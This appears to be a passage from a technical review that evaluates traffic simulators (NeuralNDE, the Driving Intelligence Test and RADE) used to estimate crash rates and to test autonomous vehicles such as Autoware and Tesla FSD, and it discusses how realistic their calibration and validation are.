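Yan and colleagues also compared three simulated crashes with real ones of the same type, filmed by roadside cameras. In the simulated angle crash, a car waiting at the south entrance pulls out without yielding to a circulating car, which can't brake in time and hits it. In the real crash, a car also enters in front of one that has the right of way.

The resemblance shows that the simulator can produce a crash for a recognisable reason. But the group chose the examples, and three crashes out of a couple of hundred are weak evidence about the rest. The police reports and camera recordings could support a broader test, such as whether simulated crashes happen at the same entrances as real ones, which the group did not calibrate the simulator to match.

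### How other simulators compare

Yan and colleagues name five earlier learned simulators from 2021 and 2022, including TrafficSim, SimNet and Symphony, and report that none of the developers had compared simulated crash rates, types or severity with real data. To their knowledge, their study was the first to do so. They add that most public driving datasets contain no crashes, so other developers have little to compare against.

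The interval for the real crash rate spans a factor of three, but simulators' crash rates differ by far more, so even a rough comparison can identify a bad simulator. The crash rates of SUMO, whose drivers avoid crashes by design, and of NeuralNDE without its safety mapping network both fall far outside the interval.

The evidence doesn't fully support the claim that NeuralNDE is "statistically representative" of real driving. It is good for ordinary driving, though probably only for the day the training data came from. Calibration gave the simulator a crash rate within a factor of about two of the real one and the right mix of common crash types. Its predictions of crash severity and near-misses are encouraging, but the most dangerous events remain almost untested.

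Other researchers can extend some of these tests. Yan and colleagues released the Ann Arbor training data and offered the simulator's source code on request, and the police crash reports are public.

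## Whether the method carries to other roads and to tests of automated vehicles

NeuralNDE's crash statistics all come from the Ann Arbor roundabout. Yan and colleagues also tried the method on a German roundabout and on a small simulated road network, but neither trial included a real crash rate.

The German data come from rounD, a public dataset of traffic recorded at a two-lane roundabout in Neuweiler, Aachen. The group used this dataset to build a second simulator, which they compared with the recordings on the same four measures of ordinary driving they had used for Ann Arbor. Public recordings seldom include the crash statistics needed to calibrate the conflict critic.

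The German trial suggests that the training procedure works at more than one roundabout, but it does not show that a simulator trained at one would work at another. NeuralNDE receives no map, so a model trained in Ann Arbor would have no information about the road layout in Aachen.

Recording every street in a city would be impractical. Yan and colleagues therefore propose using NeuralNDE only where vehicles interact in complicated ways, such as at intersections, roundabouts and highway entrances, and using rule-based driver models on the roads in between. They tried this on a four-way stop-sign intersection joined to a two-lane roundabout. On the connecting roads, the cars used IDM to follow each other and SUMO's SL2015 model to change lanes.

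In this trial, SUMO supplied both the training data and the ground truth. Over about 100 simulated hours, the combined simulation closely matched SUMO's traffic in speed, distance between vehicles and PET at both places, and in yielding at the roundabout. Learned and rule-based areas can therefore be joined without disrupting the traffic in either. But the trial involved no real drivers, and SUMO's traffic had no realistic crash rate to reproduce.

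The handover between areas would probably be harder on a real road network. In the trial, cars arriving from the rule-based roads drove much like the SUMO cars in the training data. A model trained on real drivers would have to continue from two seconds of rule-based movement that may be unlike anything in its training data.

A shortage of crash data would also be a problem. The Ann Arbor roundabout had 520 police-reported crashes in five years. An intersection with five crashes a year would have only 25 in that time, so its crash rate would have a standard error of about 20 per cent, and there would be very few crashes of each type.

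### How people drive around an AV

Yan and colleagues caution that people may behave differently around an AV, and that NeuralNDE might need further development to allow for this. The Ann Arbor recordings show how drivers treat other human drivers. If drivers treat AVs differently, a test based on these recordings would sample drives from the distribution P(x) for human traffic, which would differ from the distribution an AV faces on the road.

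The resulting bias could make an AV look safer or more dangerous than it is. Suppose (the figures are invented) that drivers cut in sharply in front of other people once every 1,000 miles, but twice as often in front of an AV, which they expect to brake. If the AV fails to avoid one in 500 of these cut-ins, it crashes once every 250,000 miles on the road but only once every 500,000 miles in the simulator. If drivers instead keep their distance from a car with visible sensors, the simulator makes the AV look more dangerous than it is. To reduce either error, the group would need recordings of people driving near AVs, not more recordings of ordinary traffic. It might need separate recordings for each AV model, since people may respond to how a particular model drives.

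The group also calibrated the conflict critic to the mistakes of simulated human drivers, and there is no reason to expect it to suit those of an AV. Suppose an AV pulls out in front of a background vehicle. The same critic would probably reject the crash, and the safety mapping network would move the background vehicle out of the way even if no driver could have braked in time. The AV would then look safer than it is, so a test would need a separate rule for conflicts that the AV causes.

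The NeuralNDE paper leaves AV testing to other work. Yan's dissertation tests two AV models, but in simulated highway traffic rather than at the roundabout.

### The Driving Intelligence Test

Liu's group later used a different kind of simulator to test an AV in city traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (May 2025) proposes that independent testers assess AVs without needing to know how their software works. One part of this assessment, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates an AV's crash rate. The group published a revised version of the paper in two parts in October 2026.

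The simulated traffic runs in TeraSim, an open-source platform the group built on SUMO. The road network is a digital copy of the Mcity test track, with a 1,000-foot stretch of main road, six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts.

In the 2025 version, the background vehicles follow each other using IDM, with parameters other researchers had fitted to two driving datasets, and change lanes using a SUMO rule with default settings. The 2026 methodology paper instead cites the group's earlier highway methods for ordinary driving, but the simulation results are the same in both versions.

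Drivers who follow these rules do not crash, so the group added human error. At each step, every driver has some probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a certain time. In the 2025 version, drivers can also overlook traffic lights and signs. These lapses lead drivers to cut in dangerously, run red lights and fail to yield at roundabouts.

The group took the idea from a US survey of crash causes, which attributes 41 per cent to recognition errors such as inattention, 33 per cent to decision errors, 11 per cent to performance errors and 7 per cent to sleep and similar factors. The mechanism imitates inattention. It does not directly represent a driver who sees the other car but misjudges the gap, so lapses of attention have to stand in for other mistakes too.

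To calibrate the errors, the group first works out how much each one contributes to each type of crash. Let A(k, i) be the contribution of error i to the simulated frequency of crash type k, and let I(i) be the factor by which the group will multiply the probability of that error. The predicted frequency of crash type k is then

R̂(k) = Σ A(k, i) · I(i), summed over the errors i.

The group chooses the factors that minimise the total absolute difference between these predictions and the real frequencies, keeping each factor between 0.5 and 2. It then reruns the simulation with the new probabilities and repeats the process.

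For example, suppose that over some distance, simulated drivers cause 10 rear-end crashes by overlooking the car ahead, and 4 angle crashes and 2 rear-end crashes by overlooking a crossing car. Real traffic has 6 angle crashes and 11 rear-end crashes over the same distance. If the simulated drivers overlook crossing cars 1.5 times as often, this should cause 6 angle crashes and 3 rear-end crashes. To produce the other 8 rear-end crashes, they should overlook the car ahead 0.8 times as often.

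This calculation assumes that crashes rise in proportion to how often the error behind them occurs, which is reasonable when errors are rare and one lapse is enough to cause a crash. But if a crash happens only when two drivers are inattentive at once, doubling the frequency of both lapses makes that crash four times as common. The methodology paper acknowledges that the proportionality holds only for small changes, and gives this as the reason for adjusting the factors in several rounds.

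### How realistic the Mcity traffic is

The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash data from 2016 to 2021. According to the 2025 version of the results paper, the group had calibrated the errors to the same data, so, as with NeuralNDE, the match mainly shows that the calibration worked. In the 2026 version, the group presents the match as confirmation of the simulator's fidelity.

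The target is also less specific than the one for the Ann Arbor roundabout. Mcity is a closed track with no ordinary traffic, so it has no real crash rate. The group used Michigan's statewide crash rate and took the mix of crash types and locations from Ann Arbor. But the test represents city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and dry weather. A statewide average can be far from the rate on a particular road. The crash rate at the roundabout, for example, is about 65 times the statewide average.

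Police reports also miss 30 to 40 per cent of minor or non-injury crashes, according to *Simulating the Unseen*, a position paper on crash prediction by Li, Cao and colleagues (2025). A simulator that counts every collision but matches crash statistics based on those reports would have 30 to 40 per cent too few minor crashes.

The group had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with its simulation. NeuralNDE, by contrast, has strong evidence that it reproduces ordinary driving at one roundabout, but it is unlikely to cover a whole town soon.

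| | NeuralNDE | Driving Intelligence Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | Learned from recordings of the site | Mostly rules, with some parameters from driving data |
| Origin of crashes | Predicted collisions that the conflict critic accepts | Drivers who overlook something |
| Fitted to crash data | Acceptance probability of each crash type | Probability of each human error |
| Needed for a new road | Recordings and crash statistics from the site | A road layout and crash statistics for the area |

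The error model has an advantage in testing AVs because the simulator does not need a critic to determine which crashes happen. A background driver who overlooks the AV will hit it unless the AV reacts. The two approaches could also be combined. The 2025 version describes the test as compatible with other ways of simulating traffic and suggests that data-driven methods could make it more realistic. The group's 2026 results paper still describes simulating human driving accurately over long periods as a significant challenge.

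### Results for Autoware and Tesla

The group estimated a crash rate for only one AV system, Autoware.Universe, which is open-source software designed to drive without human supervision under set conditions. It drove about 3,500 laps of the simulated track in traffic that the group had made more dangerous to speed up the test. After correcting for the added danger, the group estimated a rate of 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times that of the average human driver in Michigan.

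This figure could not include crashes caused by failing to detect an object, because the group gave Autoware the true positions of all surrounding objects. The 2025 version adds that the group excluded laps in which the simulation or the AV behaved abnormally, for example when the AV got stuck.

Even if errors in the simulated traffic had inflated Autoware's crash rate tenfold, it would still crash about 100 times as often as the average driver. The accuracy of the traffic matters much more for an AV that is roughly as safe as a person, because an error of a factor of two could change whether it appears safer or more dangerous than a human driver. Companies and regulators are more likely to need the test for such an AV.

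The test also found faults in the software. When a background vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware replanned its path and then got stuck. The developers fixed this after the group reported it. In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of a left turn on a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive on. It also failed to slow down for aggressive drivers when it had the right of way, which led to several crashes. A simulator can reveal such faults if it produces plausible situations, even if it doesn't produce them as often as they occur on real roads.

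The wider assessment includes tests of 14 driving skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, each with its own set of cases. Autoware passed six skills in both versions, but not the same six. In 2025 it failed on cars cutting in and on cars drifting into its lane from the same direction, and passed on turning left across traffic and merging into a roundabout. In 2026 all four results were reversed. The number of test cases had changed for three of these skills, so the choice of cases may explain part of the difference.

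The group also tested a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software on the real track. In five cases, a robotic platform carrying a dummy car turned left across the Tesla's path. In the other five, another platform carrying a dummy child crossed the road away from a crosswalk. The Tesla passed all ten, but ten cases are too few to show that its failure rate is low. If they were a random sample, a failure rate as high as 26 per cent would still be consistent with the result at 95 per cent confidence.

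To try the Driving Intelligence Test on a track, the group put Autoware in a real Lincoln MKZ and surrounded the car with virtual traffic. The car had crashes similar to those in the simulation, including one with a virtual car that ran a red light, but the group did not report a crash rate for these drives.

### RADE and adjustable risk

Liu's group has also built a traffic model that lets testers adjust how dangerous the simulated traffic is. In *RADE*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on the rounD recordings. Such a model starts with random noise and removes it in small steps to produce a realistic sample, here 3.2 seconds of movement for every vehicle at the roundabout. The simulator uses only the first 0.4 seconds of each forecast before generating a new one.

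The model also receives a desired risk level r. During training, Wang and colleagues calculated r for each recorded scene from its smallest PET:

r = exp(−5 · max(0, PET/3.2 − 0.05)).

A PET of 0.16 seconds or less gives the maximum risk score of 1, half a second gives 0.59 and one second gives 0.27. The model learns to remove noise both with and without this score as an input. When it generates traffic, it exaggerates the difference between the two predictions, which pushes the vehicles towards the requested risk. The simulator then replaces each movement with the most similar of 1,024 recorded movements to rule out impossible manoeuvres.

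Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of 30 seconds at each of eight risk levels, from 0.3 to 1. Across these levels, the crash rate (the share of episodes with a crash) rose from 20.6 to 50.6 per cent. When they also raised the traffic volume, from half the normal level at the lowest risk to one and a half times normal at the highest, the crash rate ranged from 7.3 to 88.9 per cent.

These percentages are far higher than real crash rates. If crashes happened at a steady rate within each episode, 7.3 per cent would mean about one every seven minutes, whereas the Ann Arbor roundabout had one every 64 daytime hours. This is partly by design, because even a risk level of 0.3 sets a target PET of about 0.9 seconds, and the simulator applies the target again every 0.4 seconds. A tester could use RADE to put an AV under pressure, but could not use the result to estimate the AV's crash rate on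 the road.

Ordinary driving statistics barely reflect this danger. Wang and colleagues report that distances between vehicles and yielding behaviour closely matched the recordings at every risk level, while speeds deviated slightly. But at normal traffic volume, the share of episodes with a crash more than doubled from the lowest risk level to the highest.

### Other ways to score realism

One alternative to matching crash rates is to start the simulator from many recorded moments, run it several times from each, and measure how likely it is to reproduce what the real drivers did next. This score can show whether simulated drivers respond correctly to a particular situation. A matching crash rate can't show that, because the right number of crashes may come from the wrong drivers in the wrong places. The score also needs no crash data, so testers can apply it to many roads.

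However, short recordings are a poor check on crash rates. At one crash every 64 hours, 10,000 segments of eight seconds would contain about 0.35 crashes on average. A simulator with three times the real crash rate would produce about one crash if it ran each segment once, which is too few to expose the error.

Li and colleagues warn that simulators can do well on overall statistics and still miss fatal kinds of collision, such as when a slippery road, a late reaction and poor visibility occur together. Simulators often vary such conditions independently, so dangerous combinations may come up too rarely, and counting simulated kilometres does not show whether a test has covered them. Neither NeuralNDE's roundabout data nor the fair-weather Mcity test addresses this.

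Li and colleagues propose two further checks. The first is to compare where a simulator indicates high risk with where crashes have happened. The second is to start simulations from situations that led to real crashes and compare the outcomes with what happened. The Ann Arbor data include the trajectories of recorded crashes, so Liu's group could try the second check with NeuralNDE by starting many runs a few seconds before each crash. A realistic simulator should then produce crashes far more often than in ordinary traffic, and usually of the same type as the real one.
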